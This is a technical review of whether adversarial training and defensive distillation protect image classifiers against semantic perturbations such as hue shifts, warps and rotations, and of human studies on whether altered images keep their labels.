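Some semantic attacks get past adversarial training on most images, while others hardly lower a network's accuracy. Adversarial training can protect a network even against some changes it has not trained on. The defended networks that Laidlaw and Feizi tested had trained only on pixel changes, yet they still classified most recolored images correctly. The common explanation that a network can withstand only what it has trained on is therefore too strong. *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017) states it in its strongest form, claiming that adversarial training "cannot recognize adversarial examples that do not appear during training".

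A more careful argument has four premises:

1. Adversarial training controls the loss only inside the set of allowed changes, $\mathcal{S}$.
2. Semantic perturbations usually fall outside $\mathcal{S}$.
3. Robustness does not carry far enough beyond $\mathcal{S}$.
4. The correct label stays the same.

If all four hold, an attacker can find adversarial examples that adversarial training did too little to prevent. Defensive distillation uses no altered images, so the argument against it is different.

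### Training controls the loss only inside the allowed set

This premise holds by definition. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) gives a weight update that averages the gradient of the loss over a batch, using for each training image the point in its ball with the highest loss, so no image from outside a ball enters the average. In practice the coverage is even narrower. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) defines adversarial training relative to a chosen attack algorithm, and the network trains only on the points that this algorithm finds.

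*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) gives a formal version of the problem. A threat model there is a function that assigns to each image $x$ a set of altered versions, including $x$ itself. An adversary is "unforeseen" if its set $\mathcal{T}(x)$ contains everything in the training set of changes $\mathcal{S}(x)$ and something more. A maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller, so

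$$\max_{x'\in\mathcal{S}(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in\mathcal{T}(x)}L(\theta,x',y).$$

Training lowers the left side, but the right side can stay high however low the left side gets. Neither a norm ball nor a set of hue shifts contains the other, so here $\mathcal{T}$ is their union.

The model may still be robust to perturbations outside $\mathcal{S}$. The same weights process every image, so lowering the loss for perturbations in $\mathcal{S}$ may also lower it for others.

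### Semantic perturbations usually fall outside it

Subtracting the original image from the altered one shows whether the altered image lies in the ball. The hue shifts and the brightened frog in earlier examples exceeded the budget many times over, and rotations and shifts usually exceed it too. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives a range of up to 3 pixels and 30 degrees for such an attack. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by 3 pixels shifts a vertical stroke 2 pixels wide completely off its old position. The pixels it leaves go from white to black, a change of about 1, while the usual MNIST budget is 0.3. In a CIFAR-10 photograph, a rotation of 30 degrees moves a point 14 pixels from the center by about 7 pixels, which is often enough to put background where the object was. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced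 the StAdv warp, also notes that a warp can produce a large pixel distance and still look realistic.

Some semantic perturbations are small enough to stay within the perturbation budget used in adversarial training. Examples include shifting an image of a cloudless sky, increasing brightness by 5/255, and giving a photo of a wolf in fog any other hue. If one of these changes fools an adversarially trained network, the defense has failed against a perturbation it was trained to resist, and the semantic nature of the attack does not explain the failure.

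### How far robustness carries beyond the ball

For a linear model, some robustness must carry over. Suppose a semantic change moves each color value by $v_i$ and none of them by more than $M$. The score $w\cdot x$ then changes by

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i v_i\Big|\;\le\;M\sum_i|w_i|.$$

Adversarial training against an $L_\infty$ ball penalizes this sum of weights, so it lowers the limit for every kind of change. In the cat classifier from the first section, the weights add up to about 31, so a cat image with a score of 0.5 is safe from any change that moves each value by up to 0.016, or 4/255. Suppose adversarial training reduces the sum to 4 and the image still scores 0.5. The safe range grows to 0.125, or 32/255. A recoloring that moves no value by more than 0.1 can then no longer fool the classifier, even though the classifier never trained on recolorings.

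A hue shift that turns red into green changes some values by 1, so the inequality allows the score to fall by as much as 4. The actual fall may be much smaller if the weights on red and green happen to cancel, but training does nothing to make them do so.

Deep networks are not linear, but the color results in the previous section follow this pattern. Adversarially trained networks withstood tightly limited recoloring far better than unlimited hue shifts.

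Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured the carry-over more systematically. They trained 48 networks, each against one of eight attacks, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Two of the attacks were the usual $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ ones. The other six served as the unforeseen attacks:

- $L_1$, which limits the sum of all pixel changes.
- Elastic, a smooth warp.
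- JPEG, which alters the frequency coefficients that the JPEG format stores in place of pixels.
- Fog, which adjusts the settings of a program that draws fog.
- Snow, which adjusts the brightness and direction of falling flakes.
- Gabor, which overlays a striped noise pattern and adjusts the stripes.

A raw accuracy would depend on how strong each attack happens to be. Kang and colleagues therefore compared each network with specialists. For an attack at six sizes, the score is

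$$100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy of the network at size }k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy of networks trained on this attack at size }k}.$$

A network that averages 30% where the specialists average 60% scores 50. The table's last column gives the mean score over the six unforeseen attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against $L_\infty$ | Mean score, unforeseen attacks |
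|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| $L_\infty$, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $L_2$, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| $L_2$, 18.8 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Adversarial training in a norm ball of radius 4/255 tripled the network's score against attacks not used in training. Norm-ball training therefore helps against perturbations outside the ball, but the network was still less than half as robust as networks trained specifically against those attacks.

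Training against larger $L_\infty$ perturbations eventually makes a network less robust to unforeseen attacks. Raising the training budget from 4/255 to 32/255 improved the score against $L_\infty$ by 16 points but lowered the mean score on unforeseen attacks by more than 10. A tester who used only $L_\infty$ attacks would have seen only the improvement. The loss of clean accuracy does not explain the decline, because the network with the largest $L_2$ budget was even less accurate on clean images and still scored 50.5. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network starts to fit $L_\infty$ changes too closely.

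$L_2$ training generalized better, substantially improving robustness to every unforeseen attack except fog. Training on $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ together took twice as much computation and raised the best mean score only from 50.7 to 50.9.

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, an earlier study by the same group (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), found that the reverse transfer, from warps to other attacks, is poor. Training networks on warps of size 4 or more generally raised their accuracy under large warps, but it lowered their accuracy under every other type of attack. The researchers also warn that testing at a single size can mislead. In the later study, for example, an $L_2$-trained network seemed to resist warps well until the testers made the warps larger.

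These experiments are good evidence about norm-ball training but weaker evidence about semantic perturbations. None of the six attacks changes hue or edits an attribute, and one of them, $L_1$, is defined by a norm. Warps, snow and fog come closest to semantic changes, and of these, $L_2$ training did little against only fog. The attacks also had to make the model predict a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error, so an attacker who didn't need a particular class would probably succeed more often.

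Premise 3 is therefore true of some semantic perturbations and false of others. Lee and Chung's distilled students, which had learned from adversarially trained teachers, kept only part of their robustness on unseen attacks, where they were about half as accurate as under AutoAttack. No general formula for deep networks predicts how much robustness carries over, so a tester has to measure it for each kind and size of change.

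The last premise, that the label stays the same, is a claim about how people classify the image. If people no longer see a recolored frog as a frog, a network that changes its prediction has not made a mistake.

### The separate case against defensive distillation

Defensive distillation trains its second network on the original images, with the first network's probabilities as labels. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) quotes Papernot and McDaniel as saying that the method's "most appealing aspect" is that the defender need not generate adversarial examples. But this also means that the second network is trained on no recolored or moved objects beyond those already in the training photographs. The labels can indicate that a car looks more like a truck than like a frog, but the network can't learn from them that a green car is still a car if every car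 in the training set is red. The first network is an ordinary one, so it has no special tolerance for such changes to pass on. A second network that copied it perfectly would make the same mistakes on the same recolored images.

The vanishing gradients that made distillation look effective would stop some semantic attacks too. Suppose the attacker controls an attribute $a$, such as a person's apparent age, and a generative network turns it into an image $x'(a)$. By the chain rule,

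$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=\nabla_{x'}L\cdot\frac{\partial x'}{\partial a}.$$

When the computer rounds $\nabla_{x'}L$ to zero, the product is also zero, and the attacker cannot tell whether to make the face older or younger. An attribute attack that follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss would therefore stall on a distilled network, and a careless tester might conclude that distillation protects against changes in apparent age.

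The known ways around the problem also apply here. *Defending Adversarial Attacks via Semantic Feature Manipulation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) lists three: use a better loss, take gradients from the logits, or attack an easier network and transfer the images. Laidlaw and Feizi's color attack already uses a loss based on logits.

Many semantic attacks need no gradients because they have so few values to search. An attacker who changes hue and saturation sets two numbers, whereas one who changes the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image sets 3,072, too many to search without some guidance. For rotations and shifts in whole degrees and whole pixels, the range given above contains $7\times7\times61=2{,}989$ combinations, few enough to try them all. Dreossi and colleagues searched three quantities in computer-generated road scenes (a car's distance, its sideways position and the brightness) and found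 images that Inception-v3 misclassified.

A random color search uses only the predicted label, which the temperature does not affect. For any given set of weights, the search therefore has the same result at $T=1$ and $T=100$.

Transfer is the other way to avoid the distilled network's gradients. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) gives a theoretical reason to expect it to work. The paper assumes that a generative model produces the images and that every class covers less than half of them. It proves a lower bound on the share of images for which some change up to a given size fools both of two classifiers. If the classifiers disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of unaltered images, this bound is only $2\delta$ lower than the bound for fooling one of them. Two networks that are each wrong on 1% of images can disagree on at most 2%, so the difference is at most four percentage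 points. The theorem is most informative about small changes and accurate networks, and it supports the transfer of garish recolorings only by analogy.

All of this is inference, since there appears to be no published test of a semantic attack on a defensively distilled network. In *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked ordinary networks that were neither distilled nor adversarially trained. Their attack encodes a handwritten digit as 20 numbers, each of which controls a feature such as stroke thickness or slant, and changes one of them at random over a widening range until the classifier fails often enough. It succeeded on more than 80% of inputs when restricted to one particular feature, and on up to 100% when it could use any feature. The two defenses they evaluated it against, which they call strong, are filters.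 One rejects images whose code has changed too much, and the other rejects images that differ too much from the original in pixel values.

The inference is still strong. It could fail if soft labels made a network less sensitive to color or position, and distillation did nearly double the distance to adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 in Carlini and Wagner's tests. A researcher could check the inference with little effort by training an ordinary and a distilled network of the same design on CIFAR-10 and running the 1,000-trial color search on both.

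### Evading a defense and refuting its promise

Mądry and colleagues claimed robustness only to changes in $\mathcal{S}$. A hue shift that turns a red car green is not in $\mathcal{S}$, so it evades the defense without contradicting their claim. It does refute the much broader claim that the network is "robust" without qualification.

The claim made for defensive distillation was broader. Carlini and Wagner describe it as a proposal for a general-purpose procedure to make any network more robust, without a budget or a list of allowed changes. Semantic failures would count directly against that claim, but small pixel changes had already refuted it by 2016. Carlini and Wagner then asked designers of new defenses to test them directly with a strong attack and to show that high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended network do not transfer. A defense could pass both tests with pixel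 changes and still be vulnerable to semantic ones.

Evasion may be all that matters to a user, since attackers have no reason to stay inside $\mathcal{S}$. Kang and colleagues give the example of advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained only on the previous generation of ads. Dreossi and colleagues argue that engineers should prioritize the semantic changes their system is likely to encounter, without ignoring arbitrary ones. They also point out that some errors matter more than others. In their road scenes, one misclassified car was too far away to be dangerous, while another was close enough that an automatic braking system might fail to keep a safe distance.

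### Explanations of the remaining weakness

Researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist, let alone on why semantic ones still fool adversarially trained models. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reviews the main theories and proposes another.

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks rely on features that predict the label well but that people do not notice. Adversarial training should discourage the use of such features, because an attacker can reverse them with tiny changes, but it does not discourage the use of color. If frogs in the training set are much greener than other animals, no change of 8/255 can hide the difference, so greenness remains a useful feature within the perturbation ball, but a hue shift removes it. This would explain why a network can be robust to pixel changes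 and still be vulnerable to recoloring. However, it extends the theory beyond features that people do not notice, because people see color but give it little weight when they name an object.

Another theory is that networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. The evidence for this difference is mixed. Hosseini and Poovendran designed their color attack around the human preference for shape, and they cite a study that found that networks trained on ImageNet also rely more on shape. Geirhos and colleagues later found that such networks rely more on texture. They also introduced Stylized ImageNet, a training set of photographs with altered textures, meant to make networks rely more on shape. Kang and colleagues tested a network trained on this set, along with several others that had no adversarial training. The scores are on the same scale as before.

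| Network | Elastic | Fog | Snow | Mean, six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.9 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized ImageNet | 26.0 | 16.2 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 38.8 | 28.6 | 24.7 | 23.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 26.5 | 14.1 | 12.4 | 13.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, about a billion images | 29.4 | 26.2 | 20.3 | 19.0 |

Altered textures barely helped, so reliance on texture is probably not the main cause of these failures. This may not hold for color attacks, which are not among the six.

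AugMix, which combines several simple random alterations of each training image, helped much more. That favors the more ordinary explanation that networks do worse on any data unlike their training data, including semantically perturbed images. Kang and colleagues describe unforeseen attacks in the same way. The explanation also fits Hosseini and Poovendran's finding that a network trained on color shifts kept 69.1% accuracy under them. But AugMix's mean score of 23.2 is less than half that of $L_2$ adversarial training, so varied training data is not a substitute for adversarial training on these attacks.

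One objection is that networks usually cope well with random semantic changes. Random versions of Kang and colleagues' attacks had little effect, and light snow placed by an attacker did more damage than heavy random snowfall. Wang and colleagues' defense paper proposes a detector that relies on this stability. The detector varies features such as stroke thickness and flags an image as suspicious if the network's prediction changes too often, because predictions for normal images mostly stay the same.

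Even a low failure rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying, as Hosseini and Poovendran's color search showed. When an attack searches only a few settings, the model's ordinary errors on changed data, combined with many attempts, may explain most of its success. This explanation works less well for attacks that adjust thousands of numbers inside a generative network, which behave more like pixel attacks.

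### The perceptual-manifold study

Salvatore and colleagues' own theory concerns all the images that a network would confidently assign to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for class $c$:

$$\mathrm{PM}=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\,|\,x)>0.9\},$$

where $D$ is the number of values in an image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To sample from it, they start with random noise and change the pixels to raise the probability of class $c$ until it passes 0.9. Then they measure in how many directions the samples vary. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

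$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the principal directions of the samples. Two directions with equal variance give $d=2$. If one variance is 1 and the other 0.1, $d$ is only 1.2.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. On a second measure, based on distances between neighboring samples, the network scored at least 500 and the photographs about 20. The study's summary figure mixes the two measures by comparing 3,060 with 20. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, showed a similar gap, and its set of images for a string of gibberish was as high-dimensional as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

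Salvatore and colleagues argue that this is why adversarial examples are always close by. A set that extends in nearly every direction fills much of the image space, so any photograph of a dog lies near the network's "cat" set. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random point to the set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rose to its maximum.

They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, though the most robust ones still had a participation ratio of about 250. Some samples from the lowest-dimensional classes of a network with 71.1% robust accuracy looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, while samples from a network with 43.2% robust accuracy looked like noise.

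The correlation is real, but part of it may come from the sampling method. On a network that is easy to fool, a tiny change to the starting noise is enough to reach the 0.9 confidence threshold. The samples are then still almost pure noise, which varies equally in all directions, so the measured dimension has to be close to 3,072. A high dimension on such a network therefore partly reflects how easy the network is to fool. The threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which are often only 60–70% confident on test images they classify correctly, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident. The figure for people comes from photographs, so it leaves out many other images in which people would recognize a cat, including noisy and recolored ones.

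The study is only suggestive about semantic perturbations. It measured robustness solely as accuracy under $L_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255. Its theory explains why there is always a misclassified image close to the original, but a semantic attack can use one that is farther away. When a network misclassifies a recolored parrot, the set of images it classifies as birds excludes one that people would include. Shrinking the network's sets for all classes would not add that parrot to the bird set, and might exclude more images like it.

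A more hopeful reading is that robust networks produce recognizable horses because they use some of the features that people use, which should help with semantic changes too. Measuring the accuracy of the same 18 networks under color shifts and warps would show whether robustness helps there.

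## Whether the altered image keeps its label and looks unaltered

A network that changes its answer on an altered image has made a mistake only if the image still has its original label. Many papers on semantic attacks never check this with people. Others check whether the image looks natural, which is a separate condition.

Label preservation, the first condition in Hosseini and Poovendran's definition, means that a person names the same object in both images. Imperceptibility means that a person does not notice the edit. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, write this second condition as

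$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')]-\mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\big|\le\Delta.$$

Here $x$ is the original, $x'$ is the altered image, and $R_H$ is a person's rating of how real an image looks. $\Delta$ is the largest difference in average rating that still counts as unnoticeable.

An altered image can meet either condition without meeting the other. A greyscale copy of a frog photograph still shows a frog but is clearly altered. The handwritten 3 that Tramèr and colleagues turned into a 5 may look like an ordinary 5 to someone who never saw the 3. Generative networks can also change what a photograph shows while keeping it natural-looking. Hosseini and Poovendran exclude one such attack from their definition of semantic adversarial examples because its images may show a different class.

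Which condition an attacker needs depends on who will see the image. An advertiser trying to get past an ad blocker needs customers to recognize the product, but an odd tint does little harm. If a moderator reviews anything that looks tampered with, the edit must also escape notice. If no person will see the image, the attacker needs neither condition and could submit a picture of something else instead of altering this one. The argument that semantic perturbations evade adversarial training depends only on the image keeping its label, because a network that mislabels an obviously recolored frog is still wrong.

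### The SCOOTER study

Fazlija and colleagues tested imperceptibility with 346 participants. They attacked a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255, using 2,966 photographs and six attacks. Three change colors: the hue and saturation shift, cAdv, and Yuan and colleagues' Natural Color Fool, which borrows color schemes from real photographs. The other three use diffusion models: DiffAttack, ACA, and Zhang and colleagues' probabilistic attack.

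Each participant rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 images on which one of the attacks had succeeded, one at a time, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Before starting, participants had to pass a color-vision test and pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs.

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test because failing to find a difference with an ordinary significance test does not prove that two groups are alike. In an equivalence test, researchers start by assuming that the average ratings differ by more than a set margin, then check whether the data rule this out. They set the margin at 0.2 because the average rating of real photographs varied by about that much between random groups of 50 participants.

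| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| Probabilistic diffusion attack | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |

All six attacks failed the test. The probabilistic attack came closest to passing, but its gap was still more than five times the margin. It also led people to rate the real photographs lower than in any of the other five experiments. The gap is therefore a better basis for comparing attacks than the rating of the altered images alone.

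In Fazlija and colleagues' averages for the six attacks, the more successful attacks tended to look more edited, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between success rate and the rating of altered images. This suggests a trade-off, although they conclude that an attack's success rate does not correlate with its imperceptibility. Six attacks are too few to establish a trade-off firmly, but a seventh experiment fits the pattern. It tested an attack designed to transfer between networks with as small a change as possible. The attack succeeded on only 3.6% of the photographs, its images had a mean rating of −0.52, and it failed the equivalence test.

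The images may have looked worse because the target network was robust, since fooling such a network may take a more obvious change. But people also noticed edits made against an ordinary ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues showed people an original image beside its altered version and asked which one a computer had modified. People wrongly picked the original 2.6% of the time for Natural Color Fool, 16.9% for cAdv and 25–31% for the probabilistic attack. Random guessing would give 50%. This test is harder for an attacker to pass than SCOOTER's, because viewers can compare the two images directly.

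Automated scores are a poor substitute for asking people. Yuan and colleagues argued that images from their attack, Natural Color Fool, look natural, partly on the basis of scores from an image-quality network, which were 4.94 for the altered images and 5.03 for the originals. These scores measure technical and aesthetic quality, and a photograph can be sharp and attractive but obviously recolored. SCOOTER's participants gave images from Natural Color Fool the lowest rating of all, yet the attack came first when Fazlija and colleagues combined eight automated measures into one ranking.

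### Why the simple color shift succeeded so rarely

The 14.2% success rate of the hue and saturation shift is surprisingly low. The same attack succeeded on about 90% of the CIFAR-10 images that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had classified correctly. Both tests allowed 1,000 trials per image, so search effort does not explain the difference.

The dataset does not explain it either. Yuan and colleagues ran the attack directly against four ordinary ImageNet networks, which then misclassified 78–93% of the images. These figures include images the networks already got wrong. Excluding those images, the attack succeeded on roughly 73–92%.

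Adversarial training probably explains part of the difference, but the training budget does not. The SCOOTER network was trained at 4/255 and the CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, yet the SCOOTER network resisted color shifts better. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, ImageNet networks trained at these two budgets were about equally robust to unforeseen attacks.

Other adversarially trained ImageNet networks did worse under the same attack. In Yuan and colleagues' transfer tests, color shifts turned more than a third of an adversarially trained ResNeXt's correct answers into errors, even though the attacker had chosen the shifts using a different network.

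The choice of images is the most likely remaining reason. Fazlija and colleagues started with about 39,000 photographs that each show exactly one ImageNet object. For each class, they kept the few that the target network classified correctly with the highest confidence, then removed any that already looked edited. They wanted to avoid giving attackers easy successes, but a color shift has to overcome a larger margin on such images than on typical ones. The attack would therefore probably fool this network on more than 14.2% of ordinary photographs.

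The selection may also partly explain why the probabilistic attack succeeded only 8.1% of the time here, compared with 84–91% on an ordinary ResNet-50 with randomly chosen photographs. Natural Color Fool still succeeded on 92.2% of the selected images.

### Whether the SCOOTER images kept their labels

Fazlija and colleagues include label preservation in their definition of an adversarial example, but they did not test whether the altered images kept their labels. Participants rated only how edited an image looked, and nobody asked them what it showed. The careful checks of the ImageNet labels covered only the original photographs.

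The study has indirect evidence on whether the images keep their labels. Fazlija and colleagues ran the altered images through four ordinary networks that the attacks had not targeted. One of them, a Swin-L, correctly classified 98.6% of the originals and 91.4% of the images altered by Natural Color Fool. Most of those altered images must therefore still show enough of the object for another network to name it, and a person probably could too. So Natural Color Fool seems to be a clear case of an attack that usually keeps the label but is easy to notice.

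ACA is more doubtful. The Swin-L classified only 36.3% of ACA's images correctly, and of the images that participants rated, more than half fooled all four networks. Fazlija and colleagues treat this as a sign of a strong attack. But they also describe ACA's results as entirely new images that "only vaguely resemble" the originals and often show the main object in an abstract form. If some of them no longer show the object at all, the networks were right to change their answers. Only human labels could show how many of the 42.8% are real successes.

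### Small changes that alter the label

The opposite error occurs when the correct label changes but the network's answer does not. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) that an attacker can change the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations. Researchers call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example. The name is confusing because adversarial examples in the usual sense keep their correct label.

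Robustness to small pixel changes can cause a classifier to keep its original answer when the correct label has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, describe a digit classifier that first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. It withstands most small changes because few of them push a pixel across 0.5. However, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.4 could add grey strokes with a value of 0.4 to a white 1 so that it looks like a 4. The classifier would turn those strokes black again and still label the image "1". Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network relies on similar thresholds.

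Tramèr and colleagues used human labelers to test whether altered images keep their labels. For each of 100 MNIST digits, their program slightly rotated and shifted training images from other classes to find the closest match. It then altered the original to look more like that match, within a limit on the size of the change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labeled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new one.

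The table shows how often the program changed the label, and how often three networks then also gave the new label. The PGD-trained network used an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3. Binary-ABS is another MNIST defense.

| Budget | Label changed | Undefended network | PGD-trained network | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| $L_\infty$, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
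| $L_\infty$, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% | 8% |

The undefended network gave the new label more often than either defense in every row, though the samples are small (21% of 100 digits is only 21 images). Only the 0.3 row covers changes that the PGD-trained network was meant to withstand, and in that row it never gave the new label. Editing by hand changed the label of 88% of the digits at the larger budget, compared with 26% at 0.3.

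Even a correct mathematical proof of robustness does not prevent this problem, because the proof can cover altered images that people no longer label the same way. Tramèr and colleagues tested a certified network whose answer provably stays correct on 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4, provided that the original label still applies. On the 100 images that the program altered within that limit, the network's answer matched the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

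### The trade-off between the two errors

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no single budget can prevent both errors. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives image $x$ a different label. A network trained with a budget below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ may fail on larger changes that preserve the label, but a network that keeps its answer beyond $\varepsilon^*(x)$ misclassifies the image whose label has changed.

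Suppose a certain image of a 3 is at an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.4 from the nearest image that people read as a 5, and at a distance of 1 from a copy of itself shifted sideways. Adversarial training with a radius of 0.3 does not cover the shifted copy. Training that succeeded at a radius of 1 would cover it, but would also force the network to call the 5 a 3. Adversarial training therefore cannot cover semantic perturbations just by using a larger norm ball, because that ball also contains images with other labels.

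Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that networks with larger budgets agreed less often with people on the relabeled digits. Even budgets below 0.1 made networks worse than an undefended one, although changes that small should rarely alter a digit's label. Apparently, a trained network tends to keep its answer even when the changes are larger than those it trained on.

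Standard tests miss this error because the test set contains few images that would reveal it. MNIST digits are centered, upright and nearly black and white. A network can therefore use features that people do not rely on, such as the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and remains useful after changes of 0.4. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack brought the networks' answers closer to people's, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

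It is less clear how much this matters for photographs. The usual budgets are much smaller than on MNIST, though Bartoldson and colleagues' small study suggests that some attacked CIFAR-10 images lose their label even at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and some defenses aim for robustness at 32/255. However, they also note that it is harder to find two images with different labels but nearly the same logits on a robust network than on an ordinary one. The trade-off therefore concerns a network's final answers to limited changes and does not imply that robust networks ignore meaning in general.

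### Counting only genuine successes

Attack papers usually count a success whenever the network's answer changes. If the label has changed too, the new answer may be correct. Let $s$ be the share of altered images that fool the network according to the attacker, and $c$ the share whose label has changed according to people. The share $g$ of genuine successes then satisfies

$$\max(0,\;s-c)\;\le\;g\;\le\;\min(s,\;1-c).$$

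Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on MNIST and asked five people to name the altered digits. PGD made the classifier give the chosen wrong answer on 25.3% of the images, and people failed to name the original digit on 11.6%. The share of images on which PGD succeeded and people still recognized the original digit is therefore between 13.7% and 25.3%. The researchers' own attack had a reported success rate of 100%, but people recognized the original digit in only 92.6% of its images.

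The true figure may well be near the lower end of the range, because the changes that fool a network can also change an image's correct label. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues adjusted several attacks until most images only just fooled the network. With two of the older attacks, most of the altered 1s took on the shape of the target digit.

Altering an image to fool an adversarially trained network carries a particular risk of changing the image's true label. When Zhang and colleagues generated images with the sole aim of raising the probability of a class, they got clear digits from an adversarially trained network but only vague shapes from an ordinary one. An attacker who alters an image so that a robust network classifies it as a 7 may therefore turn it into an actual 7.

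Hosseini and Poovendran reported no human test of their CIFAR-10 images. They relied on people's tendency to recognize objects by shape and on their own impression that the objects were still recognizable. This assumption is reasonable for classes such as trucks and frogs, but ImageNet has much finer categories, some of them partly defined by color. All six SCOOTER attacks succeeded on one photograph from the class "green lizard", and Natural Color Fool gave it a prominent red coloring. People would surely still see a lizard, but they might not choose "green lizard" from ImageNet's thousand categories. To find out, researchers would have to ask people who have not seen the original to pick a category for the altered image.

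## Adversarial training extended to semantic perturbations

Adversarial training can cover semantic perturbations if the trainer adds them to the set of allowed changes, $\mathcal{S}$. Networks trained this way withstand the added changes far better than networks trained on a norm ball alone. However, they usually lose some clean accuracy and some robustness to pixel changes, and they can still fail on changes outside $\mathcal{S}$.

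### Searching over angles and hues instead of pixels

Let $T_\phi(x)$ be the image $x$ after a transformation with parameters $\phi$, such as a hue shift or an angle of rotation, and let $\Phi$ be the range the attacker may choose from. The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues then becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\phi\in\Phi}L\big(\theta,T_\phi(x),y\big)\Big].$$

The trainer's problem is the same as before, but the attacker now searches over a few parameters instead of thousands of pixel values. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, adapt PGD to this search. For a parameter with a range from $a$ to $b$, each step is

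$$\phi\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_{[a,b]}\Big(\phi+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial\phi}\Big)\Big).$$

Brightness is the easiest case to follow. A brightness change $\delta$ adds the same amount to every pixel value, so $\partial L/\partial\delta$ is just the sum of the gradients for all the pixel values, leaving out any that are already fully black or white. One training step on a photograph of a frog goes as follows:

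1. Pick a random brightness change between −0.2 and 0.2, say 0.03.
2. Hold the weights fixed and add up the pixel gradients. If the sum is positive, brightening the image raises the loss, so increase $\delta$ by the step size, about 0.07.
3. Do this seven times. If the sum stays positive, $\delta$ goes from 0.03 to 0.10, then 0.17, then 0.20, where the limit stops it.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss on the brightened photograph, which keeps the label "frog".

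The final image differs from the original by 0.2 at nearly every pixel value, far outside the usual norm ball.

A tester could check this result by trying many brightness levels, but this kind of search takes much more computation as the number of parameters grows. Ten settings for each of five parameters make 100,000 combinations per image.

### Training on several kinds of change at once

Most people training a model would want to add robustness to semantic changes without losing robustness to norm-bounded ones. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tried two ways of doing this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. Both attack each training image once with every type of change. The "max" strategy then trains on the altered copy with the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy trains on all of them.

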